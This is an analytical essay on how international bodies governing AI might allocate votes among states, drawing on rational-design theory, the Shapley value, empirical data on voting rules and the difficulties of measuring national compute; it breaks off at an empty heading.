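# Voting Rules and Unequal Control in International AI Institutions

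## Why larger contributors get more control

Control over an international organisation is a state's ability to get the decisions it wants or block those it does not want. Organisations divide this control among their members in very different ways. In the United Nations General Assembly, every state has one vote. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, large economies have far more votes than small ones. On the UN Security Council, each of the five permanent members can block a resolution alone. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes how, in disputes over such rules, rich states repeatedly demand more power because they contribute more money, while poor states appeal to sovereign equality, the legal principle that all states have the same status.

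The same dispute arises over artificial intelligence. Training and running AI models takes compute (specialised chips and the data centres that house them), and a handful of states host most of it or are home to the firms that own it. An international body that sets limits on AI, or builds AI jointly, needs these compute-rich states as members. Otherwise it may fail, because its rules will not cover most of the activity they are meant to govern. But if these states join and run the body, the other members may not accept its decisions.

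Stone's *Controlling Institutions* describes this bind for organisations that deal with the United States. An organisation that strays too far from US policy becomes irrelevant to Washington, but one that Washington captures risks losing its legitimacy, meaning its members' belief that it has a right to decide for them. The review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) applies the point to AI, arguing that nobody can design AI institutions separately from the distribution of power, and that talk of what "we" should do hides the differences between states, international institutions and technology companies. China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Eleven months later, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, still found no settled answer to who would pay and who would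 decide.

### How an international body can decide

Most of this literature defines an international institution as an explicit arrangement that states or other international actors negotiate and that requires, forbids or permits certain behaviour. This includes organisations with a headquarters and staff, and rules alone, such as diplomatic immunity, but not unspoken understandings. Institutions that make decisions need rules for doing so, and most of these rules combine a few basic forms.

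| Rule | When a decision passes | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No member objects; usually no vote takes place | Any member willing to object openly |
| Unanimity | Every member agrees | Any member |
| Simple majority | More than half the votes are in favour | With equal votes, nobody |
| Supermajority | The votes in favour reach a higher threshold, such as two thirds or 85 percent | With equal votes and many members, nobody |
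| Weighted voting | The votes in favour reach the threshold, and members cast different numbers of votes | Any member with a large enough share |
| Written veto | The required votes are in favour and no veto holder objects | Each veto holder |

A member can have a veto even if the rules do not mention one. If a decision needs 85 percent of the votes, a member with 16 percent can block it, because the others together hold only 84 percent.

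Almost all international organisations have official voting rules in their charters, yet many often decide by consensus (Lockwood Payton 2010). The voting rule still matters in such cases, because governments know who would win a vote, and one that would lose has little to gain by holding out. Where consensus is the only rule, a single objection can block a decision. In March 2011, Turkey's objection held up NATO's operational planning over Libya. In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) surveyed the main systems and judged all of them unsatisfactory in some way. They attributed this less to great powers than to the intellectual difficulty of designing a rule that lets the group act efficiently and also protects each member's legitimate interests, since these aims conflict.

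### The rational design framework

The most influential account of why states choose one rule over another is *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), in which the political scientists Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal proposed that states design institutions to further their own goals, so designs differ with the problems states face. The three disagree with realists, who think institutions do little more than reflect state power. They argue that if realists were right, governments would not fight so hard over design, and old designs would not outlast the balance of power behind them. Japan and Germany, for example, still play modest roles at the UN because of a decision made in 1944–45 to leave them off the Security Council.

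The framework has five design features, of which control is one. (The others are membership, the scope of issues, centralisation and flexibility.) Koremenos and her co-authors accept that control also depends on who finances an institution and how it elects its officials, but they concentrate on voting because it is easy to observe. Two things matter most to them: whether all members have equal votes, and whether a minority can block. They then link control to features of the problem in three conjectures:

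- V1: the control of each individual member falls as the number of members grows.
- V2: control becomes more unequal as the contributors become more unequal.
- V3: each member's power to block unwanted outcomes rises with uncertainty about the state of the world, that is, about what the consequences of decisions will be.

The paper calls these statements conjectures and does not derive them formally. Each rests on a sketch of an argument and on related results from game theory.

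The argument for V1 is that vetoes block more proposals as a group grows. Suppose each member finds a given proposal acceptable with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Under unanimity, the proposal then passes about 60 percent of the time with ten members, 8 percent of the time with fifty, and almost never with 190. Each state would like a veto for itself, but it also gains when the others have none. In a large body, that gain can outweigh the loss of its own veto, and states then accept that they will sometimes be outvoted. Koremenos and colleagues cite the European Union, which moved towards qualified majority voting as it took in new members. A state that loses too often can still leave, which limits what it risks by giving up its veto.

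### The price of entry

Of the conjectures, V2 bears most directly on compute-rich states. It starts from an important contributor, which in the framework may be a state that pays more dues or one whose behaviour is vital to the institution's success. Such a state has an outside option, which is what it would get by staying out. It asks for control as a condition of joining, and the other states agree if its participation is worth more to them than the control they give up. On this account, the founders of the UN gave the permanent members their privileges because enforcement needed their military and financial support.

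A hypothetical example shows the conditions for this exchange. Suppose a compute-rich state values staying out at 5, joining with equal votes at 4, and joining with extra control at 6. The other states together value a body without it at 2, a body that includes it on equal terms at 10, and a body that gives it extra control at 7. They would prefer equal terms, but the large state would then stay out, because it does better outside. Their choice is therefore between a body without it, worth 2, and one that gives it extra control, worth 7, so they concede. If the large state demanded so much control that the body was worth only 1 to the others, they would do better to go ahead without it.

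If the large state's outside option were 3 instead of 5 and everything else stayed the same, including its contribution, it would join with equal votes. The others would not need to offer it anything more, provided they knew this. They might not know, because a government has an incentive to exaggerate how content it would be outside. A large contribution therefore explains why the others would be willing to offer more for a state's participation, but they have to do so only if the state also has a good outside option.

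A state's outside options also give it bargaining power after it has joined. Stone argues that states with attractive alternatives cannot credibly commit to obey rules that disadvantage them on issues they care intensely about. He argues that the United States can act alone unusually often, whereas most other governments can reach most of their foreign policy goals only through international organisations. Two members with similar contributions may therefore have very different bargaining power.

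### The Shapley value

To support V2, Koremenos and her co-authors cite the Shapley value, a formula from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of how groups divide what they produce together. Lloyd Shapley, who devised it, described it in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) as a measure of a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If players arrive one at a time and each receives the value its arrival adds, a player's Shapley value is the average amount it receives over all possible orders of arrival.

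A joint project worth 12 needs state A and at least one of states B and C. The three states can arrive in six orders. In four of them, A arrives second or third and adds the whole 12. In the other two, A arrives first and the second state adds the 12, B in one order and C in the other. Each state receives the average of what it adds across the six orders, which is 8 for A and 2 each for B and C.

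In general, for a player i among n players, with v(S) standing for what a coalition S can produce without i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the players in S arrived before i, and the second is what i adds to S.

The formula gives more to states that are harder to replace, and these are not always the largest. If the project needed all three states, each would receive 4, however much equipment A brought. If A could choose any one of eleven partners, A would receive 11 and the partners would share the remaining 1. Smaller states can also increase their shares by acting together. If B and C commit to joining only as a pair, the project needs both A and the pair. Each side then receives 6, so B and C get 3 each instead of 2.

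The Shapley value is not the only reasonable answer. In *Comparing the Core and Shapley Value in an Example*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham compare it with another standard solution, the core, using a game with the same structure of one veto player and two others. A division is in the core if no group of players could do better by breaking away. Here, the only such division gives A everything. If B received 2, A and C would have 10 between them, but they could produce 12 without B, so they would drop B. The same reasoning removes C's share. Competition between B and C drives both their shares to zero. Game theory thus supports the intuition that an indispensable state does well, but does not settle whether it gets 8 or 12.

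### Paying in something other than votes

A larger gap in the argument is that the Shapley value divides gains, while V2 is about control. A split of 8, 2 and 2 is compatible with any voting rule. The three states could vote as equals and still give A its 8 through money, privileged access to whatever the project produces, or exemptions from some of the rules.

Koremenos and her co-authors give examples of such compensation, though they discuss them under the scope of institutions rather than control. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states whose behaviour was vital to the treaty, in return for their agreement to forgo nuclear weapons. In *Rational Design*, the article that closes the project, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) discuss rivers that one country pollutes and another drinks from. An agreement is useless without the polluter, so the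 polluter is as important as any contributor could be, but its downstream neighbours can win it over with compensation. They also concede that the framework needs a fuller and more explicit analysis of power.

V2 therefore also needs a reason why large contributors would take control rather than some other benefit in return. One possible reason is that members cannot write down in advance what the body should do in every future situation. A state that accepts a promise of money or access depends on later decisions to honour it, and votes protect the promise. Another is that the benefits of control make up for the contribution. *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), a World Inequality Lab working paper, presents a model in which turning contributions into votes makes influence relatively cheap for large economies and lets them steer an organisation's resources towards partners they favour.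 Both reasons seem sound, but neither means that contributions must bring votes. IMF members tripled the Fund's resources in 2009 through credit lines, which, unlike its quotas, carried no votes.

With AI, some of the alternatives to rewarding large contributors with control look weak. Money is worth less to a state that is already rich, and access to AI systems is worth less to one whose own firms build them. Exemptions could be worth a great deal, but if the body exists to limit the most powerful AI systems, exempting the states that build them would remove the limits that the other members joined to secure. Control is therefore a comparatively attractive reward, at least in a body that regulates. A joint research project can offer more benefits besides control.

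### Blocking power under uncertainty

V3 assumes that states are risk-averse, meaning that they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average result. A government that cannot foresee an institution's future decisions wants a way to stop the worst of them, either through its own veto or through a supermajority rule that lets a group of states block them. Koremenos and her co-authors compare this to US legislators' habit of funding a project in every member's district, so that no member risks being outside the winning majority.

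The same reasoning applies to small states. One that cannot tell what AI will do to its economy or security has as much reason to seek blocking power as a compute-rich state, and perhaps more, since leaving the body would hurt it more. V2 and V3 therefore conflict for a body whose subject is both unequal and uncertain, because V2 implies more control for the states with the compute and V3 implies blocking power for every state. There is some sign that founders of organisations feel pressure to protect every member even where power is very unequal. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that veto rights and exit clauses are more common the greater the disparity of power among the members.

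Raising the voting threshold to reassure small members reduces a large state's advantage in blocking decisions, which it may have made a condition of joining. Suppose one state holds 40 of 100 votes and twelve others hold 5 each. If a decision needs 75 votes, the large state can block it alone, while the small states need six votes against to do so. At a threshold of 85, four small states can block, and at 95, two can. Under unanimity, any small state can block as easily as the large one. A higher threshold also makes every decision harder to reach, which is the problem behind V1.

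Members can get some protection in other ways. An escape clause lets a state set aside a particular obligation, which is in effect a veto that applies only to that state. A withdrawal clause lets it leave altogether. Both are less useful in a body that limits dangerous AI, because the states most able to use them are the ones whose compliance the others need. Vetoes can also be temporary. The parties to the Antarctic Treaty could change it only by unanimous consent for its first thirty years, which protected each of them while they learned how the arrangement worked. After that, any party could press for renegotiation under majority rule.

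## What the record of international organizations shows

Koremenos and her co-authors published their conjectures alongside eight case studies by other scholars, on subjects from postwar trade to the treatment of prisoners of war. Each contributor concentrated on the conjectures most relevant to the case. This produced 37 tests, spread unevenly over the five design features. Koremenos and colleagues graded the results on a four-step scale, which gives these totals:

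| Design feature | Tests | Supported | Weakly supported | Not supported, with qualifications | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | 8 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Scope | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Centralisation | 12 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Control | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flexibility | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 37 | 25 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The framework as a whole did well, but only four tests concerned control, and Koremenos and colleagues themselves called the findings on it sparse. V3, which links blocking power to uncertainty, passed both of its tests. V2, which links unequal control to unequal contributions, received weak support in its one test. V1, the conjecture that members lose individual control as their number grows, failed its only test.

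That failure came from John Richards's study of postwar aviation. All the countries in the scheme had to agree on airline fares for major routes, and governments kept this control even as more of them joined. Koremenos and colleagues attributed this to the symbolic and military importance of air transport, which made any loss of sovereignty very damaging. Richards also saw strong national control as the governments' response to uncertainty about the aviation market, so the case supported V3 while counting against V1.

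Even this small set of tests may overstate the evidence. Duffield (2003), in *The Limits of “Rational Design”*, judged that at most two or three of the eight studies could test the framework systematically. Some of the others were mainly mathematical models, and some dealt with arrangements that hardly fit the project's definition of a negotiated institution.

### The European Payments Union

The only test of V2 involved a contributor far richer than its partners. After the Second World War, western European governments traded through about two hundred bilateral agreements, each meant to balance trade between two countries. They were short of hard currency (gold and dollars), so a government that had used up its credit with one partner set quotas on what it bought from that partner or, in extreme cases, stopped trading with it. A clearing union would let a country use what one neighbour owed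 it to pay another. *Multilateralizing Trade and Payments in Postwar Europe* (Oatley 2001) cites a 1948 estimate that full clearing could cancel $278.9 million of the $762.1 million in outstanding debts. The first clearing that year cancelled $1.7 million. Governments could not tell how much hard currency a full system would cost them, and most stayed out or kept a veto over each transaction.

In 1950 the United States put up the money for the European Payments Union, which could then pay creditors more than it collected from debtors. According to Oatley, US officials calculated that if the Union's rules had applied from October 1948 to March 1950, creditors would have received $535.5 million in gold and debtors would have paid in $106 million. American funds would have covered the difference.

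The United States had withheld this money for two years because it feared that European governments would use it to keep discriminating against American goods. It therefore wanted the Union to have strong influence over their economic policies, and it obtained majority rule on the Union's managing board so that no single government could hold up a decision there. The Europeans limited the board's authority in return, and each government kept a veto over the board's decisions in the parent body, the Organization for European Economic Cooperation.

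Koremenos and colleagues call this modest support for V2, and it is hard to rate it higher. The compromise gave the United States no extra votes. Majority rule helped Washington by weakening each European government's veto, but those governments recovered the veto one level up. The United States also had influence through conditional aid, but this lay outside the Union's voting rules. Oatley attributes the weak result more to peculiarities of the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, than to the framework.

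### Voting rules in larger samples

Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, collected the founding rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations created between 1944 and 2005, about 80 percent of those that met their criteria. Each had at least three member states, a permanent secretariat and regular plenary meetings. Blake and Payton recorded how each organisation's highest body made ordinary decisions of substance and sorted the rules into three classes: unanimity, which gives every member a veto; majority voting with equal votes, including supermajorities; and weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others. According to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note, about 35 percent of the organisations use unanimity, 45 percent majority voting and 20 percent weighted voting.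 The data do not show how often only a few members hold a veto, because such vetoes can exist in smaller councils, and Blake and Payton coded bodies in which all members take part.

Weighted voting is concentrated in banks and funds and in organisations that regulate a single commodity. Other things equal, the probability of weighted voting is 76 percentage points higher in the first group and 30 points higher in the second. Having a major power among the founders raises the probability by only 8 points. Without any of these features, it is between 2 and 7 percent, whatever the number of members. Unanimity is 48 points more likely in security organisations, and 36 points more likely in economic organisations other than banks and commodity bodies.

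This pattern fits V2 where contributions are easy to count. A bank needs its members' money, and a commodity agreement needs the main producers or consumers. But the test is indirect because Blake and Payton did not measure what each member contributed. V2 is also about the degree of inequality, and they put all weighted systems in one class, whether one member holds nearly half the votes or the differences are slight.

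V1 does much better here than it did in aviation. In Blake and Payton's model, the probability of a unanimity rule is about 50 percent with about five founding members, about 25 percent with 15, and close to zero with more than 40. Hooghe and Marks (2014) likewise treat giving up the national veto as a response to the difficulty of cooperating in large organisations. Vetoes are so common partly because many organisations start small. Half of those in Blake and Payton's sample had fewer than ten founders.

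An important contributor sometimes prefers a veto for everyone to extra votes for itself. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, whose members produced the ore used to make aluminium. Under majority voting, it would have been in a permanent minority. The other founders agreed to unanimity to secure its membership. This protected Australia but gave it no more control than the others, because every founder had the same veto.

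Unequal votes don't always reflect contributions either. Hooghe and Marks's data on international authority, which cover 76 organisations annually from 1950 to 2010, record whether an assembly weights its votes and on what basis. *How We Apply the Coding Scheme* (2017) gives examples. The World Bank weights votes by financial contribution, and the European Coal and Steel Community weighted them by coal and steel output. Both fit V2. But the Nordic Council and the European Union's Council of Ministers weighted votes by population, and until 1975 the South Pacific Commission gave its colonial founders an extra vote for each of their territories.

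Founding rules may also be a poor guide to later practice. Blake and Payton argue that organisations rarely exchange one voting system for another, but Gould (2016), in *Decision-Making in International Organizations*, coded the rules of 219 organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in decision-making by consensus. If members still look to the written rule for what will happen when consensus fails, as Lockwood Payton argues, the founding rule still matters, though its effect is less visible than a count of charters suggests.

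### Power, precedent and norms

Even a close match between contributions and control would not prove that states had traded one for the other. Duffield objects that the framework used by Koremenos and colleagues leaves out power. A powerful state can win a favourable rule with threats or payments, whatever it contributes to the organisation. Koremenos and colleagues had argued that this omission would bias their results only if power were correlated with the factors they included, and they saw no reason to expect that. Uncertainty about the climate, for instance, does not depend on which states are strong. Duffield replies that power affects the severity of distribution and enforcement problems, both of which the framework includes.

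Their defence looks weakest for V2, because large contributors are usually powerful too. Koremenos and colleagues describe how, at the founding of the IMF, the US government used its bargaining power to cap contributions at what Congress would authorise, so that no other state could end up with more votes. Power therefore shaped the contributions that determined the votes. In Blake and Payton's data, however, the type of organisation predicts weighted voting well, while a general measure of power predicts it poorly. This favours V2, although major powers may be getting their way informally.

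Leading states may also value votes more in some organisations than in others. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026) model a leading state that gains less from a larger vote share when the organisation's staff have more expertise, because expertise limits how far the staff slant their recommendations. Two organisations with the same distribution of contributions could therefore have different voting rules.

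Duffield also objects that states seldom design institutions from scratch. Where a suitable institution exists, they may prefer to use it rather than go to the trouble of creating another. They can also copy its rules. The IMF and the World Bank adopted weighted voting in 1944, and most international lenders outside the UN system also use it. If later founders followed this precedent, the 25 banks and funds among Blake and Payton's economic organisations do not represent 25 independent bargains. Koremenos and colleagues accept that history matters, and give the example of Japan and Germany at the UN.

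Alexander Wendt, who wrote an outside response for the project, suggested that states may adopt some rules because they think them right. He expected rigid obligations in fields such as human rights, where nobody would write an exemption for mass murder. Koremenos and colleagues replied that in Koremenos's random sample of 149 international agreements, 24 percent of the human rights agreements had escape clauses, compared with 5.4 percent of the economic ones. This is a good reply about escape clauses, but it does not settle whether norms shape voting rules. Developing countries campaigned against weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s, and new organisations have adopted it less often since the late 1970s. Either a growing norm of equality or a fall in the number of new banks and commodity bodies could explain the drop.

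Wendt also pointed out that the framework treats uncertainty as a known list of outcomes with known probabilities, and Koremenos and colleagues conceded this. This limitation matters for V3 because a government that cannot list the possible outcomes will struggle to judge what a veto is worth. Governments negotiating over advanced AI may be in that position.

Koremenos and colleagues replied that they had not aimed to defeat rival theories, and that different theories can explain different aspects of the same institution. They also noted that V2 roughly matches realist intuitions. But if power and contributions lead to the same prediction, a successful test of V2 cannot distinguish between them.

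### Organisations that nobody founded

All these comparisons cover only institutions that states managed to create. Suppose strong states demand weighted votes in 100 negotiations. The other states agree in 40 of them and refuse in the other 60, where the plan collapses. A dataset of organisations would contain only the 40 bodies that were created, all with weighted votes. Strong states would seem to get the control they ask for every time, although they failed in 60 of the 100 negotiations.

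A refusal can even look like confirmation of V2. If the other states go ahead without the strong one, they form a body whose members make fairly similar contributions and have equal votes, as V2 predicts. Forethought tentatively suggests that the International Seabed Authority, which oversees deep-sea mining, failed to bring in the United States because its members would not accept weighted votes. That disagreement appears in the record only because the Authority was created anyway.

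Koremenos and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on existing institutions may cause significant selection bias. Blake and Payton's sample probably has a further, smaller bias towards economic organisations and those with major powers among their founders, because voting rules were easier to find for these organisations.

### How a leading state chooses its partners

The size of the leading state may also affect who joins. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London 2008) models a leader that picks a group of partners and asks each for the same level of effort. This effort costs each partner the same, but the amount it adds to a common good is proportional to the partner's size. Each further unit of effort adds less and costs more. All states enjoy the good, including those that contribute nothing. If a partner shirks, the leader halts production for several rounds before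 cooperation resumes. Large states tolerate higher demands than small ones because the same effort from them adds more to the good, which they also enjoy.

In one worked example, the leader has size 0.86 and five other states have sizes 0.02, 0.17, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.85. If the leader wants all five as partners, its best option is to ask for an effort of 13.89. If it leaves out the smallest, it can ask for 14.98, and the total amount of the good rises from 23.79 to 25.12. Leaving out the next smallest as well reduces the total to 20.49, so a narrower group is not always better.

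Stone and colleagues then simulated thousands of worlds, keeping the combined size of the other states at 2 while the leader's size rose from 0.65 to 1. In worlds with many small states, the average effort the leader demanded rose from 1.80 to 2.86, and the combined size of its partners fell from 0.88 to 0.64. A larger leader thus gathers a narrower group of partners that contribute more. One reason is that a larger leader wants more of the good. Another is that its threat to stop production is less believable, because it would lose so much itself.

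The leader can avoid this problem if it can easily deny the good to states that do not contribute. Those states then all have a reason to join, and in the model the largest leaders prefer this arrangement. Where exclusion is impractical, as with a stable climate, large leaders have more reason than small ones to fund institutions that detect shirking sooner.

This model has no voting and assumes that the leader has the right to set the terms. It is relevant to V2 because V2 takes the membership as given. If a dominant state admits only a few heavy contributors, their contributions may be much more equal than those of states in general, and equal votes within the group would not be evidence against V2. The choice of members could also depend on the kind of AI body. Members of a joint project can withhold the AI systems they build from outsiders, which favours a closed group. Protection from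 dangerous AI benefits members and non-members alike, so a leading state that wanted it would have more use for an institution that monitors compliance.

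## Compute as a contribution to an AI body

If states receive control in return for their contributions, someone has to measure those contributions. For an AI body, the obvious one to measure is compute. The research organisation Epoch AI can use customs records to estimate where chips end up because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other states share the remaining 18 percent or so. The American lead is growing. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported from Epoch's data that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026.

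These shares measure processing capacity, and other units give different results. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are less powerful on average. The United States has 45 percent of the world's operational data centres, according to Allianz Trade figures in The Asset. This is far below its share of compute, because data centres vary in size and many do no AI work.

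Most states have very little AI compute. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study by researchers from Oxford and Aalto universities, surveyed nine cloud providers that hold about 70 percent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the study counted 225 cloud regions, or clusters of linked data centres, and found AI chips in 132 of them. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had the infrastructure to train AI models.

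### Location, ownership and the supply chain

The Oxford and Aalto researchers separate three questions about a country's compute: how much is on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. The third can be extended to the whole supply chain, since the firm that sells a chip depends on others to make it. Choosing between location and ownership has little effect on which country ranks first, but it greatly affects how the other countries rank.

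| Basis of the count | Leading states | Main gainers compared with a count by location |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | United States (72 percent), China (about 10 percent) | |
| Nationality of the owner | United States (at least 71 percent) | States whose firms build abroad, chiefly the United States |
| Place in the supply chain | United States (design), Taiwan (fabrication and packaging), South Korea (memory), Netherlands (lithography), Japan (materials) | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan |

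Epoch AI estimates that five American firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The full American share must be higher, because other American firms, such as SpaceX and CoreWeave, also own large numbers of chips. States that host foreign data centres lose most from a count by ownership, since they have compute on their territory but may own hardly any.

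The rest of the industry shows the same divergence. The *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps 137 positions in the AI supply chain, from raw materials to finished services. Swiss companies are linked to nine of these positions, but activity in Switzerland accounts for only one. Vietnamese companies are linked to one, while activity in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government controls the activity.

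Counting contributions by role in the chip supply chain favours states that host little compute. Almost all the computing power behind leading AI models comes from chips made by one foundry in Taiwan, TSMC, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC needs lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print the finest circuits. AI chips also need fast memory, and South Korea's SK Hynix is a leading maker of it. Japan supplies much of the specialised material used in chipmaking. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* treats memory, packaging and the processor as separate constraints, so a shortage of any one can hold back production.

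There is no natural way to turn these positions into percentages. China leads in AI-related exports by value, with 18 percent of world trade, followed by Taiwan with 12 and Hong Kong with 11, while South Korea has 6 and Japan 3. But the Dutch position rests on having the only supplier of an essential machine, regardless of the machine's price. Under the Shapley value, the Netherlands could therefore have as strong a claim as the United States in a project that still had to build its chips.

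The claim is weaker where the chips already exist, because a data centre keeps running if ASML stops selling machines. But the existing stock soon becomes a small part of the total. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of the stock is always less than a year old, so whoever can interrupt supply has power over most of next year's compute.

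Several states can interrupt the chip supply, and they depend on each other. American export rules apply to foreign products made with American technology, so the United States shares control over what Dutch and Taiwanese firms may sell. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China has some 90 percent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, although Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations, and a body that gave it votes as a state would probably lose China's participation.

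### Supplying compute and accepting limits

In a joint research project, a state contributes by supplying compute. Its contribution is the amount it supplies, which may bear little relation to the amount in the country. A state with ten million chips that lends 100,000 of them contributes less than a state with one million that lends 200,000. The project can measure the compute as it arrives and stop crediting a member that fails to deliver. Since private firms own most of the hardware, a government would usually have to buy or rent the compute first, so the contribution would also have a price.

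A body that limits or inspects AI development needs restraint and access from its members rather than compute. Members show restraint by not building systems they could build, and they give access by letting inspectors see what their developers are doing. Both are most valuable when they come from the states with the most advanced developers, so the largest contributor to such a body is also the member that most needs supervision.

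V2 covers both supplying compute and accepting limits, but control affects the two differently. A state with many votes in a joint project can steer the research towards its own interests, but the project keeps the compute the state has delivered. A state that received many votes in an inspectorate in exchange for accepting limits can use those votes to escape them, by voting down an inspection of its own laboratories or loosening a limit that has begun to constrain it.

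Suppose the other members value effective limits on a compute-rich state at 10. They think the limits have a 90 percent chance of holding with equal votes, which makes the body worth 9 to them, but only a 40 percent chance if the state can veto inspections, which makes it worth 4. A joint research project is worth 10 to them with equal votes and 7 if the same state dominates it. If they can get 5 without the state in either case, they should concede control of the project but refuse the veto over inspections. If they can get only 2, they should concede both. The lower figure may be more realistic when one country holds over 70 percent of the world's compute. The case for giving a compute-rich state control is weaker in a regulatory body, but the others may still have to accept it if the state has a good enough alternative to joining.

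A recent inspection of a company suggests what can happen when the inspected party has a say. The evaluator METR examined how far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, under terms that let Anthropic redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated reason was that the material could help other AI developers go faster. That reason is respectable, but the redactions also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, and an outsider who sees only the redactions cannot tell how much each consideration counted. METR could still publish its main conclusions and reveal that redactions had occurred, whereas a state with a veto could keep the inspectors out altogether.

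Access is valuable partly because developers often haven't released their best systems. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic had an unreleased model in November 2026 that scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, while its best released model scored 179.4. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic has postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Here, too, companies are offering the restraint and access, and a government can promise them to an international body only if it has the legal power to impose them at home.

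Compute-rich states have legitimate reasons to want influence over a regulator. Their experts know which limits are workable, and inspections could expose their trade or military secrets to rivals. Neither reason requires giving them a say over inspection findings. A body could give these states a strong voice on general standards and on how confidential information is handled, while excluding each member from decisions about its own compliance.

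### A voting formula based on compute

The simplest formula would give each member votes in proportion to its compute. The first difficulty is that the members are states, while the owners of compute are mostly firms. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* shows that several parties can have a claim to the same chips. Cloud companies own most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, and outside investors may own part of a data centre under a technology company's name. American cloud companies also build abroad fairly often. If an American firm builds a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese customer, the formula's rules must specify whether the United States, Malaysia or China gets the votes.

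The owner's home state, the host state and the customer's state each have a case for receiving the votes that a data centre's chips earn. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. The host can cut off the electricity, and it also bears a risk. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that adversaries who want to harm a rival may target its data centres overseas. The customer decides what the chips do. A formula could split the votes among the three, but any split would be arbitrary, and counting the chips once for each state would inflate the total.

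Compute figures are uncertain, especially for China. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat their data on Chinese compute as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and information about the country's infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute. That leaves roughly 1.3 million H100 equivalents that weren't smuggled, so the total could be from 1.6 to 2.9 million. China's votes could nearly double depending on which end of that range the body accepted. These estimates exclude compute that Chinese customers rent abroad, which US rules generally permit, according to Epoch AI.

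Official statistics would not settle how much compute each member has. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. Technical methods for verifying a chip's location could help. American policymakers already see them as a way to catch smugglers, according to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), but using them in a voting formula would require every member to accept them.

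Members would not have a clear incentive to report their compute truthfully. A state wants to overstate its compute when the figure determines its votes and to understate it when the figure determines what inspectors may visit. A body could use one declaration for both purposes, so that every extra vote brings extra inspection. This would restrain exaggeration, but a state that cared more about secrecy than votes would still hide chips.

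Even an accurate count would soon be out of date. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew only that fast, all the chips in a founding count would make up about 1 percent of world compute five years later. A member that added nothing would lose nearly all its votes, and frequent recounts would keep reopening the argument over control. Vote shares would also depend on the unit used to measure compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold, because memory and the links between chips also improved. States with newer hardware would therefore prefer to count capacity to run AI agents.

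The most serious objection is that allocating votes by compute gives states an incentive to build more of it. Suppose a decision needs 85 percent of the votes and a state holds 14 of the world's 100 units of compute. It cannot block the decision alone, because the others hold 86 percent. If it builds three more units, it has 17 of 103, the others fall to 83.5 percent, and it gains a veto. States already have other reasons to build. *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. A body set up to slow a race would therefore give states another reason to speed up. Freezing the shares at a fixed date would remove the incentive afterwards but encourage a rush to build beforehand. In a joint project, the incentive is harmless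 or even useful, provided that votes are allocated according to the compute members deliver to the project.

### Compute and capability

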